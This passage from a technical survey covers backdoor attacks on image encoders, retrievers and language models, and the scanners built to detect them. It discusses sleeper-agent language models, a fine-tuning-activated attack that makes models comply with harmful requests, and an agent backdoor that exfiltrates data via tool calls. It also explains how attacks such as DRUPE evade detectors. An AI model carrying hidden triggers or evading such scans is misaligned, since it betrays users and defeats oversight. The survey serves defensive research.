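When the trigger is an ordinary word such as "author", users can also set off the backdoor by accident. On 90 unmodified questions containing that word, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the clean ones. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) goes further and uses common grammatical errors as the trigger. According to Xu and colleagues, that attack promotes passages the attacker has inserted into the collection. Xu and colleagues' own attack doesn't require inserting anything, but the attacker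 must know of a document that the user's collection will contain.

Fine-tuning on clean data hardly affected the backdoor that retrieved irrelevant documents. On HotpotQA, F1 with the trigger was 25.62% before fine-tuning and 25.46% after five passes through 27,500 clean examples. Pruning 30% of the weights before fine-tuning made little difference. Xu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can process the retriever before release so that several detectors are worse at separating triggered queries from clean ones, while the attack still works.

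### Models that write text

A generative language model has no fixed list of classes, so the attacker chooses a target behaviour instead of a target class. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant its opinions or write exploitable code when the trigger is present. In *SilentCall* (2026), an AI agent makes an extra tool call that sends data to the attacker when the system date is in 2026.

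The earlier margin argument still applies to each token, because the model's final layer scores possible next tokens as a linear classifier scores classes. But a long answer takes hundreds of tokens, and many different answers can count as the same behaviour, so closeness to a single target vector no longer describes well what the attacker needs. The attacker also has an advantage over NeuBA's attacker, because the released model includes the final layer and they can test the backdoor before publishing the model.

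The best-known example is the "sleeper agent" models that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. *SilentCall* describes models that wrote harmful text in response to cues such as the stated year and kept doing so after safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such models pass standard safety evaluations because the trigger is ordinary context and the models behave helpfully without it. Safety training on prompts without the cue has the same limitation as fine-tuning on clean pictures.

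*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tests a backdoor that lets an attacker extract the user's fine-tuning data with a special instruction. The extracted text matched the user's data more closely as fine-tuning increased from one pass to ten. Fine-tuning clearly didn't remove the backdoor, but the closer match doesn't mean that the backdoor grew stronger, because more passes also make the model memorise more. The paper's explanation, which resembles the one for rare words, is that the special instruction is so unlike the user's data that fine-tuning barely affects the model's response to it. A harder test would add training on unrelated tasks, as *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) does with programming and mathematics problems.

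Other attacks take effect only after the user fine-tunes the model, as Poison-then-Hide does in image encoders. *Watch your steps* (2025) presents FAB, which trains a model to look harmless at release but to develop a chosen behaviour once a user fine-tunes it on almost any dataset. (Jin and colleagues' image experiments included a different, earlier attack with the same name.) In tests on small language models, the chosen behaviours were inserting advertisements, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The attacker controls neither the user's data nor the training settings, but the behaviour may not appear if it conflicts with the user's task.

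Unlike Poison-then-Hide, FAB uses fine-tuning as the trigger, so the behaviour needs no secret word afterwards and is easier to catch. A user who tests the fine-tuned model would probably notice advertisements in its answers. But they would have to repeat the safety tests to discover that it now complies with harmful requests, and many users would consider that unnecessary after harmless training.

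### Scanning language models for triggers

Language models can memorise parts of their training data, including the examples used to implant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, published in 2026, uses this memorisation to find triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the scanner prompts a model to reproduce such examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers by their effects on the model's output and attention. The scanner therefore works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour.

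The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies, it found a working trigger in most but not all. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest open models. The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 13.

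Searching for recurring strings works best when the trigger is fixed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes harder cases in its tests. One model quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Another adopts a romantic tone when a user reveals acute emotional distress. No single word activates either backdoor, so a scanner may have no string to find.

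A user can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites linear probes that distinguished sleeper-agent models about to misbehave from the same models behaving normally, scoring above 99% where chance is 50%. Some of the probes were trained without examples of the trigger. But researchers had built these models for the purpose, and an attacker's model might not show such a clear signal. The same survey reports that a specialised form of adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, so removal may be possible even when ordinary safety training fails.

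Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find the trigger without running the model, by ranking every token in the vocabulary with a statistic calculated from the fine-tuned model's weights. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker had adapted the backdoor to the scan, the scan succeeded in none of 16 cases. Eight of these models had been altered in the same way, and their backdoors still worked every time. In the other eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scan examined, but the scan's method of combining the rankings put a different token on top.

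## Why a clean validation set does not reveal the backdoor

Before using a model, developers normally test it on a validation set, a collection of labelled inputs kept out of training. The clean accuracy they measure estimates how often the model will be right on similar inputs. A backdoor acts only on inputs that contain the trigger, and the validation set almost certainly has none.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could plant a backdoor that approves any application whose requested amount ends in certain digits, and then sell those digits to applicants. Random checks of past applications would be very unlikely to expose the backdoor.

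### How often a test set would contain the trigger

If a share p of the test inputs carry the trigger, the measured accuracy is

(1 − p) × accuracy without the trigger + p × accuracy with the trigger

Even if the model gets every triggered input wrong, the trigger can lower the measured accuracy by at most p. Suppose the trigger arises by chance in one input per million. The most it could take off the expected accuracy is 0.0001 percentage points, and the probability that 10,000 test images include at least one triggered image is

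1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. To have a 95% chance of including one, the tester would need about three million labelled images.

A single triggered image in the validation set would do little to reveal the backdoor. A classifier with 95% accuracy mislabels about 500 of 10,000 images, and a cat labelled as a truck because of the trigger would be one more mistake among them.

Most image triggers would occur by chance even less often than one in a million. A faint, optimised pattern covering a whole photograph would practically never arise by chance. But ordinary words do appear in normal test data. A large enough test of Xu and colleagues' search model would include questions with the trigger word "author", though the tester would still have to notice what the failures had in common.

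### Reading the changes in TransTroj's clean accuracy

A backdoor can also give itself away if planting it damages the model's performance on clean inputs. To see such damage, the tester has to separate it from sampling error, the variation that comes from testing on one set of images rather than another. For an accuracy a measured on n images, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

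At 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, the margin of sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points either way. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 scored 95.45% with the clean encoder and 95.41% with the TransTroj encoder, a difference of 0.04 points, or four images.

Both classifiers took the same test, so comparing them only on the images where they disagreed would be more sensitive, but even this wouldn't help here. The clearest possible evidence would be four disagreements, all in favour of the clean encoder. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either encoder, all four would favour the same encoder one time in eight.

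The attack sometimes changed accuracy more than this. The table compares this result with the three largest changes in the main TransTroj experiments. The last column is the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two accuracies, calculated as if each classifier had been tested on its own sample of images.

| Model and task | Test images | Clean accuracy, clean encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Change (points) | Margin of error (points) |
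|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 95.45% | 95.41% | −0.04 | ±0.6 |
| ViT-B/16, pets | 3,669 | 92.75% | 89.26% | −3.49 | ±1.3 |
| VGG-11, pets | 3,669 | 87.03% | 83.46% | −3.57 | ±1.6 |
| VGG-11, Caltech 101 | about 1,735 | 93.09% | 95.45% | +2.36 | ±1.5 |

With ViT-B/16, the backdoored encoder led to about 128 more mistakes on pets than the clean one, far more than sampling error can explain. But a user would notice this only by training a second classifier on a clean ViT-B/16. On its own, the backdoored encoder's 89.26% accuracy looks like a good result for 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and it is higher than the clean ResNet-18's 88.09%.

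A change in accuracy is hard to interpret even when a clean model is available for comparison. In the last row, the backdoored VGG-11 did better than the clean one on Caltech 101, also by more than sampling error would explain. Planting a backdoor involves extra training, which can help or harm performance on a particular task, and fine-tuning the same model with different random seeds can also give different accuracies. The table has one result for each combination, which is too few to separate these causes. A loss of three points is a reason to investigate a model, but ordinary differences in training could also produce it.

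Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. If a backdoor lowered accuracy on one of the 37 breeds by 10 points, the average would fall by less than 0.3 points. Checking each breed separately would help only a little, because with about 99 test pictures per breed, the margin of error at 90% accuracy is about 6 points.

### Why guessing the trigger rarely works

A tester could instead add patterns to the test images and check whether the predictions shift to one class. This might expose the simplest triggers. BadEncoder's 10 by 10 white square has only 529 possible positions in a 32 by 32 image, so a tester who happened to try white squares of about that size could find it. But the attacker can choose any size, colour or pattern, and the tester doesn't know which to try.

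TransTroj's trigger changes the whole picture. At 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, it consists of 150,528 numbers. The tester wouldn't need to match them all, since a pattern close to the trigger would probably work too. But random guesses in so many dimensions are almost never close. If the tester shifts each value up or down at random, the cosine similarity between the guess and the trigger will typically be about

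1 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0026

which means the two patterns are almost unrelated. The probability of reaching even 0.1 is less than one in 10^300.

Optimisation is much more efficient than guessing because it can use the model's responses to guide the search. Several scanners use trigger inversion, which works this way.

### Scanning the finished classifier

Two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, check a classifier for backdoors without needing the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class and flags the model if the one for any class is unusually small. ABS looks for internal neurons that push the output strongly towards one class, builds a trigger that activates them and measures how often it works.

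In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested both scanners on classifiers for house numbers, everyday pictures and road signs, all built from one backdoored encoder. The reference image was a house number showing the digit one, and only the house-number task included the target class. The same paper introduces the DECREE scanner.

| Downstream task | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder | Neural Cleanse score (flags above 2) | ABS score (flags above 0.88) |
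|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 69% | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday pictures (STL-10) | 76% | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 82% | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners flagged the house-number classifier, where the attack succeeded 100% of the time, but missed the other two. Neural Cleanse's score for that classifier was only just above its threshold.

A website that wants to check encoders before publishing them would have to guess the attacker's target class and obtain labelled data for a task that includes it. Each scan in the experiment took 3 to 16 minutes, so computing time is a smaller obstacle than choosing the task.

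The result is less discouraging for the people who build the classifiers. The user working on house numbers was most at risk from this encoder, and either scanner would have warned them. The trigger might still cause errors in the other two classifiers, but Feng and colleagues don't give success rates for them. The experiment also used only one encoder. Neural Cleanse did much worse on Jin and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers, even though the classifiers' task included the target class.

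These scanners could in principle work with zero-shot classification, though Feng and colleagues argue that they can't because there is no trained classifier to scan. CLIP's sentence embeddings serve as class weights, so a scanner could search for a trigger for each sentence. The user would still have to include a sentence for the target class.

A third kind of scanner learns to recognise backdoors from examples of clean and backdoored models. According to Feng and colleagues, one such method would need 2,048 encoders of each kind, and creating a single backdoored encoder can take 48 hours. At that rate, training the backdoored ones one after another would take about 11 years.

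### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical scanner, though a better scanner might catch others that these miss.

Their definition compares two training procedures. An honest one produces a model h, and a dishonest one produces a model h′ together with a secret key that lets the attacker turn any input into a slightly different one that the model misclassifies. A detector D examines a model and answers either "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is

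|Pr[D(h′) = backdoored] − Pr[D(h) = backdoored]|

A detector that calls every model backdoored has an advantage of 0, and a perfect one has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has an advantage close to 0. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

The definition has two versions. In black-box undetectability, the detector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In white-box undetectability, it also has the model's full description, including every weight.

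Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that an attacker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks for a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. In a photograph, the signature could be in the last bit of some colour values, where nobody would see it. If the signature is valid for the rest of the photograph, the added part changes the model's answer. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as before.

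A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The earlier calculation was for random test images, but even a tester who chooses each input based on the outputs for earlier ones won't find a difference in any realistic amount of time. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help, because a signature for one image isn't valid for another.

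However, an inspector with access to the weights could easily discover the added part, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. Users of openly published models have that access, so the white-box version matters more to them.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The main white-box theorem concerns random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. Each feature has the form

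cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers and b is another random number. Training leaves g and b alone and adjusts only the weights that combine the features into a decision between two classes.

The attacker follows this procedure but draws each g from a slightly different distribution, so that for a secret key k, the product g · k is always close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 3.5. Adding k to the input then shifts the angle inside the cosine by nearly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of the feature. Suppose two features have the values 0.8 and −0.3 and the classifier's weights are 1 and 2. The total is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the classifier predicts the positive class. With the key added, the features become −0.8 and 0.3, the total is −0.2, and the classifier predicts the negative class.

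To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to notice that the lists g, as points in a space of many dimensions, lie in thin parallel layers along one unknown direction. This is trivial for someone with the key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that without the key, it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and the newest encryption standards depend on this. A second construction, for one-hidden-layer networks with a more common activation function, relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a planted cluster in a large random graph.

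In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the first of these backdoors with two standard Python libraries, so the construction doesn't require special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. This is only weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, since a cleverer test might find a difference. The case for undetectability rests on the proof and the lattice assumption, which Collins and colleagues didn't try to test.

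### What the theorems don't show about encoder backdoors

The theorems prove only that some undetectable backdoors exist. BadEncoder is certainly detectable, because its triggered inputs form a tight cluster that a scanner can find. No one has proved that TransTroj or the dormant backdoors described earlier are undetectable. They have evaded particular scanners in experiments, but a new scanner could detect them.

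The white-box theorems also cover only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Encoders such as CLIP have many layers and learn their weights from data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors could survive further training, but they show that the signature backdoor can. They also show that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes its weights. However, a user who tried to fine-tune a fully rebuilt network would find that it learned nothing, which would be suspicious.

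The backdoor may not stay secret once the attacker uses it. In the random-feature construction, the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the same key to every input. Anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting the original from the triggered input.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) raises the more basic objection that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples for the lattice-based model that are stronger than the backdoor's. If so, the key gives the attacker no special power. This objection conflicts with the 2022 paper's claim that the backdoor needs a much smaller change to the input than a natural adversarial example does.

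### Attempts to extend the result to deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks: even a detector with unlimited computing power could tell a backdoored network from a clean one only slightly better than chance. Their backdoor is a secret pattern that the attacker can add to any input while leaving the model's output almost unchanged. They prove that nobody without the secret can efficiently find two such inputs with nearly the same output. This could help an altered picture pass for the original in a system that compares embeddings, but it doesn't move the picture to a target class. The network's first layer must also be random and frozen, which isn't true of the pre-trained encoders discussed so far.

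*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider range of networks. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in this scheme even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary models don't have.

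In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a backdoor under random noise in the final layers of a standard image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time. Three scanners, including Neural Cleanse, distinguished backdoored classifiers from clean ones with an average advantage of 0.12 across three datasets. The paper proves that no efficient detector can do much better, assuming that sparse PCA is computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint signal that affects only a few unknown coordinates of noisy data.

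The proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original to which Choudhary and colleagues added similar noise. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce such a copy. In theory, the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, but the backdoored classifier's clean accuracy was 1.5 to 8.5 points lower than the original's. A tester who knew the original's accuracy could detect the larger losses with an ordinary test set, which undetectability should rule out. Either the noise causes part of the loss, or the theorem describes these models only approximately.

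Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. It reduces accuracy on clean data only slightly. They conjecture that the attack is undetectable but don't claim to have proved it.

Both attacks change only the layers after the encoder, so a user who replaces the old classifier with a newly trained one, as is usual, also removes the backdoor. The attacks therefore threaten people who use a downloaded classifier as it is. They don't establish that anyone can hide a provably undetectable backdoor in a deep, trained encoder.

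### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

If detection can fail, a user might try to neutralise any backdoor without first finding out whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper had already analysed one such defence, randomised smoothing. The user adds random noise to several copies of an input and averages the model's answers. This provably works against triggers that are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger, or train the model to give the wrong answer for every input near the triggered one. More noise would stop a larger trigger but also make the model less accurate on clean inputs.

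The method in the 2024 paper avoids inputs near the suspicious one. Suppose the correct output is a number that depends linearly on the input, as in a simple formula for the price of a house. To estimate the output for an input x, the user picks a random straight line through x and runs the model on two random points on it. If the model outputs 7 at distance 2 from x and 9 at distance 3, the output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so it must be 3 at x. The user repeats this with other lines and takes the median. A backdoor might make the model output 50 at x, but the user never runs the model on x.

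The defence works because each random point, on its own, looks like an ordinary input. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs must be correct on most of these points, whatever the attacker has made it do on other inputs. So although clean accuracy can't reveal the backdoor, it is enough for the defence to work in this setting. The user needs no access to the model's weights and, in the basic version, no labelled data.

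Small errors in the model's answers grow when the user extends the line back to x. To guarantee an answer within a distance δ of the correct one, the basic version needs a model whose answers are usually within δ/(20n), where n is the number of values in the input. For a picture with 150,528 values, the model would have to be about three million times more precise than the final answer. A refined version reduces this factor but requires labelled data.

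The guarantees also require the correct labels to follow a suitable mathematical rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have methods for functions that are nearly linear or polynomial, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. For polynomials, the growth in error rises steeply with the degree. Image labels such as "cat" or "truck" are not known to follow any such rule in the pixel values, so the guarantees don't yet cover image classifiers built on pre-trained encoders.

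## Scanning the encoder itself

A website that hosts encoders has no downstream classifier to scan, but it can still check the embeddings for signs of tampering. Early encoder backdoors place the embeddings of triggered inputs far from those of clean data and close to one another.

### Distance and concentration

In Tao and colleagues' BadEncoder measurements, the distance between triggered and clean inputs was 0.1073, about 14 times the distance between two clean batches (0.0075). The average similarity between pairs was 0.99 for triggered inputs and 0.27 for clean ones.

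All the triggered pictures contain the same white square, which could by itself make their embeddings more similar. Feng and colleagues ran 1,024 pictures through a clean encoder and a backdoored one, with and without the trigger, and calculated the average similarity between pairs of embeddings.

| Encoder | Pictures without the trigger | Pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
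| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

On the clean encoder, the square raised the similarity by only 0.07, so almost all of the concentration comes from the altered weights.

Both traces fit BadEncoder's objective. Its first term, L₀, is lowest when every triggered embedding points in the same direction as the reference image's, so training removes the variety found among embeddings of real truck pictures. The objective doesn't penalise triggered embeddings for differing from clean ones in other ways, such as length.

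The table also shows that without the trigger, the two encoders give almost the same similarity, 0.22 and 0.24, so a tester can't simply measure the traces. A detector has to reconstruct something like the trigger, as DECREE does, or wait for triggered inputs to arrive, as Beatrix does.

### How DECREE works

DECREE, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, searches for the smallest pattern that gives many different pictures nearly the same embedding. It doesn't need labels, a downstream classifier or any knowledge of the target class. The scan has four steps:

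1. The tester collects about 1,000 unlabelled pictures and starts with a random pattern t and a random mask m. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which is the share of that pixel that the pattern replaces. A picture x becomes x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × t.
2. DECREE adds the pattern to a batch of pictures, runs them through the encoder and calculates the average cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings.
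3. An optimisation procedure adjusts the pattern and the mask to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99.
4. DECREE divides the size of the final mask by the largest possible size. If the result is below 0.1, it flags the encoder.

The published definition of the mask and the search objective are inconsistent. The mask is defined as the share of each pixel that the picture keeps, so minimising it would make the pattern as large as possible. The results make sense only if the search keeps the pattern small.

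A large enough pattern will work on any encoder, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all pictures identical. But in a backdoored encoder, a small patch is enough to send every picture to the region around the reference image. A clean encoder has no such region, so the pattern must cover much more of each picture. In an example from Tao and colleagues, the pattern for a clean encoder was about 12 times as large as the one for an encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor. The smaller pattern also looked much like the real trigger, though in a different position.

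The pattern that DECREE finds can be much smaller than the real trigger. The default white square covers 9.8% of the picture but scored only 0.037, and a square covering 19.1% scored 0.049. Feng and colleagues explain that the encoder learns to respond to only part of the trigger. A threshold of 0.1 can therefore catch triggers that cover more than a tenth of the picture.

The scan also took only 15 to 20 seconds, and in one test 50 pictures were enough. The pictures don't have to come from the encoder's own training data. DECREE still separated clean from backdoored encoders trained on CIFAR-10 when it used pictures from STL-10.

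### The test on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean encoders and 333 backdoored ones. BadEncoder, which targets a reference image, produced most of the backdoors. Carlini and Terzis's data-poisoning attack, which targets captions such as "a photo of a truck", produced the rest.

| Encoders | Number tested | Number flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 111 | 2 | 1.8% |
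| Backdoor aimed at a reference image | 297 | 297 | 100% |
| Backdoor aimed at captions | 36 | 33 | 91.7% |

DECREE classified 439 of the 444 encoders correctly (98.9%). Feng and colleagues report separate accuracies of 97.7% to 99.1% for three sources of target classes, counting the same clean encoders each time. The three backdoored encoders that DECREE missed all had backdoors aimed at captions containing the word "one". These attacks use many versions of the caption, which probably makes the triggered embeddings less concentrated.

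This result is excellent, but the test was favourable. Feng and colleagues included backdoors aimed at a reference image only if their attack success rate was at least 99%, so the test provides little evidence about weaker ones. All the encoders were ResNets, in three sizes. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because two false alarms among 111 clean encoders are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 6%.

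### What DECREE assumes about the trigger

DECREE assumes that the attacker uses a fixed patch that works on every picture. Feng and colleagues tested it on three attacks outside the main test. It detected CorruptEncoder, which uses a patch, with a score of about 0.08. It missed CTRL, whose trigger spreads over the whole picture, with a score of about 0.23. It also missed the attack from *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, with a similar score, but this matters less because that backdoor succeeded less than 10% of the time.

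The assumption looked reasonable in 2023. Feng and colleagues tried two more complicated triggers from research on ordinary classifiers in BadEncoder, one that warps the whole picture and one that differs from picture to picture. Both succeeded about 10% of the time on a task with ten classes, which is no better than chance.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* also tests an attacker who knows how DECREE works and trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered inputs apart. The results suggest that hiding the backdoor better makes it less effective.

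| DECREE score (flags below 0.1) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.056 | 99.73% |
| 0.084 | 93.60% |
| 0.140 | 69.90% |
| 0.276 | 31.00% |

The natural explanation seemed to be that such an attacker has two conflicting aims, pulling every triggered embedding towards the same target while pushing the embeddings away from each other. Feng and colleagues concluded that an attacker would struggle to evade DECREE and keep a high success rate.

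### How Beatrix finds outlying inputs

Beatrix examines inputs as they reach a model. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed it for ordinary classifiers, including ones whose trigger differs from picture to picture. A triggered picture may get the target class's label, but its internal features usually differ from those of pictures that really belong to the class.

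Beatrix checks products of features as well as single features. Suppose a layer has two features, and pictures of trucks have values near (3, 1) or (1, 3), so the product is close to 3. If a triggered picture has the values (3, 3), each value is normal for a truck, but the product is 9. The full table of products between pairs of features is a Gram matrix, and Beatrix also builds tables from higher powers of the features.

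For each product, Beatrix uses a few clean pictures of the class to calculate the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. It treats values within ten deviations of the median as normal. With a median of 3 and a deviation of 0.2, the normal range is 1 to 5. A product of 9 is 4 above the top of the range, and Beatrix divides this excess by the top of the range to get a score of 4 / 5 = 0.8. It averages the scores over all the products and flags the picture if the average exceeds a threshold.

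The user sets the threshold from clean images, for example so that 95% of them fall below it. That threshold will also flag about 5% of clean inputs during deployment.

On triggers that differ from picture to picture, Beatrix had an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. (F1 combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) Ma and colleagues normally gave Beatrix 30 clean pictures per class, but it could still identify the target class with eight. It also remained effective when up to five of the 30 supposedly clean pictures carried a trigger.

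An encoder has no classes, so Tao and colleagues adapted Beatrix to inspect embeddings. They tested it on an encoder with the BadEncoder backdoor, using 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean pictures. It flagged 987 of the triggered pictures and 48 of the clean ones. On an encoder poisoned with Carlini and Terzis's method, it flagged 856 triggered pictures and 48 clean ones.

### DRUPE, an attack without either trace

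In 2024 Tao and colleagues presented DRUPE, an attack that removes both traces. Five of the paper's six authors had also worked on DECREE, so they probably knew how to run the scanner properly. The paper compares DRUPE with BadEncoder and with two attacks on ordinary classifiers, WB and AdvEmbed, which the team adapted to encoders. The table gives results for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with road signs as the downstream task. For Beatrix, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing.

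| Attack | Attack success rate | Relative distance from clean inputs | Similarity among triggered inputs | Beatrix accuracy | Encoders flagged by DECREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.31% | 12.95 | 0.99 | 96.95% | 10 of 10 |
| WB | 98.55% | 1.98 | 0.97 | 53.20% | 10 of 10 |
| AdvEmbed | 94.88% | 2.67 | 0.98 | 47.40% | 10 of 10 |
| DRUPE | 97.22% | 0.92 | 0.34 | 51.65% | 0 of 10 |

These distances are on a different scale from the earlier 0.1073, because Tao and colleagues divided them by the spread of the clean data. If the ratio of about 14 from their first measurement also holds here, two batches of clean inputs would be roughly 0.9 apart. DRUPE's triggered inputs would then be about as close to clean data as one clean batch is to another.

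WB and AdvEmbed removed only one of the two traces. Both brought triggered inputs close enough to clean data to get past Beatrix, but the inputs stayed tightly concentrated, and DECREE flagged every encoder. DRUPE reduced both the distance and the concentration. Averaged over nine combinations of training data and task, the relative distance was 12.27 with BadEncoder and 0.77 with DRUPE. The similarity among triggered inputs was 0.96 with BadEncoder and 0.39 with DRUPE, close to the 0.31 for clean inputs.

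The attack still had an average success rate of 97.65%, compared with 99.01% for BadEncoder. The trade-off that Feng and colleagues found in 2023 was therefore specific to the evasion method they tried.

DRUPE was less effective in some other settings. In zero-shot classification with CLIP, its success rate was 91.37%, compared with 99.53% for BadEncoder. When the user fine-tuned the whole model to classify everyday pictures, DRUPE's success rate fell from 96.72% to 48.55%. BadEncoder's backdoor also tends to weaken under full fine-tuning, so DRUPE's concealment may not have caused this drop.

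Tao and colleagues also tried to improve detection by adding a distance measure to DECREE's search. The new version flagged all ten encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, nine of ten with WB, and none with DRUPE. It also flagged nine of ten encoders from a simpler attack that had escaped Beatrix. That attack only gave triggered embeddings a normal length, which is therefore not enough to make triggered inputs look like clean ones.

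DRUPE still leaves some concentration of embeddings within groups of triggered pictures. The attacker uses several reference images, and triggered pictures that match the same one may have similar embeddings. When Tao and colleagues gave DECREE a set of pictures of which 80% belonged to one such group, it flagged nine of ten DRUPE encoders and no clean ones. When the share was 60%, it flagged two DRUPE encoders, and at 40% it flagged none.

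A defender without the trigger doesn't know which pictures belong together. With three equal groups, the probability that 15 random pictures all belong to the same one is

(1/3)^14 ≈ 0.0000002

or about one in five million. Sorting clean pictures into three groups by their embeddings helped very little, and gave DECREE an accuracy of only 60%. A better way of finding the groups might succeed, since the calculation covers only random selection.

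### Why matching the target class isn't the same as blending in

A group of triggered pictures can stand out from clean data even when each one has the embedding of a genuine truck. A single such picture blends in, because the clean data also contains genuine trucks.

Suppose half of the clean pictures are trucks with the embedding (1, 0) and half are cats with the embedding (0, 1). The average clean embedding is (0.5, 0.5). If the trigger sends every picture to (1, 0), the average triggered embedding is (1, 0), which is about 0.71 from the clean average, even though each triggered picture has the same embedding as a clean truck. The triggered embeddings are also more concentrated, since every pair has a cosine similarity of 1, while random pairs of clean pictures have an average similarity of 0.5.

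Pictures of real trucks also vary, so a group of triggered pictures can be more tightly clustered than the class it imitates. BadEncoder matches triggered pictures to one or a few reference images, which cover only a small part of the class. An attacker can make the cluster less tight by spreading the triggered pictures over the whole region that a classifier would label "truck".

An attack cannot send nearly every triggered input to one class and also make the embeddings of triggered inputs match the distribution of clean ones exactly. If the user's classifier labels 97% of triggered inputs as trucks but only 10% of clean ones, the share of embeddings in the truck region differs by 87 percentage points between the two groups.

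DRUPE's small distance is compatible with this. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far embeddings would have to move, so it can be small when many of them are only just across a boundary. The version Tao and colleagues used also averages over many random directions in embedding space, so a difference along one direction has little effect. The embeddings are therefore "indistinguishable" only in the sense that particular measurements don't separate them.

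A defender can rarely use the remaining difference. To see it, they would need to know the target class and have many triggered inputs to compare with clean ones. If an attacker sends three triggered pictures to a system that handles thousands of truck pictures, the share of pictures classified as trucks will hardly change.

### Later tests of the detectors

Studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that DECREE and Beatrix catch BadEncoder, but they report several newer attacks that evade detection. For example, DECREE missed the dormant backdoors of Poison-then-Hide.

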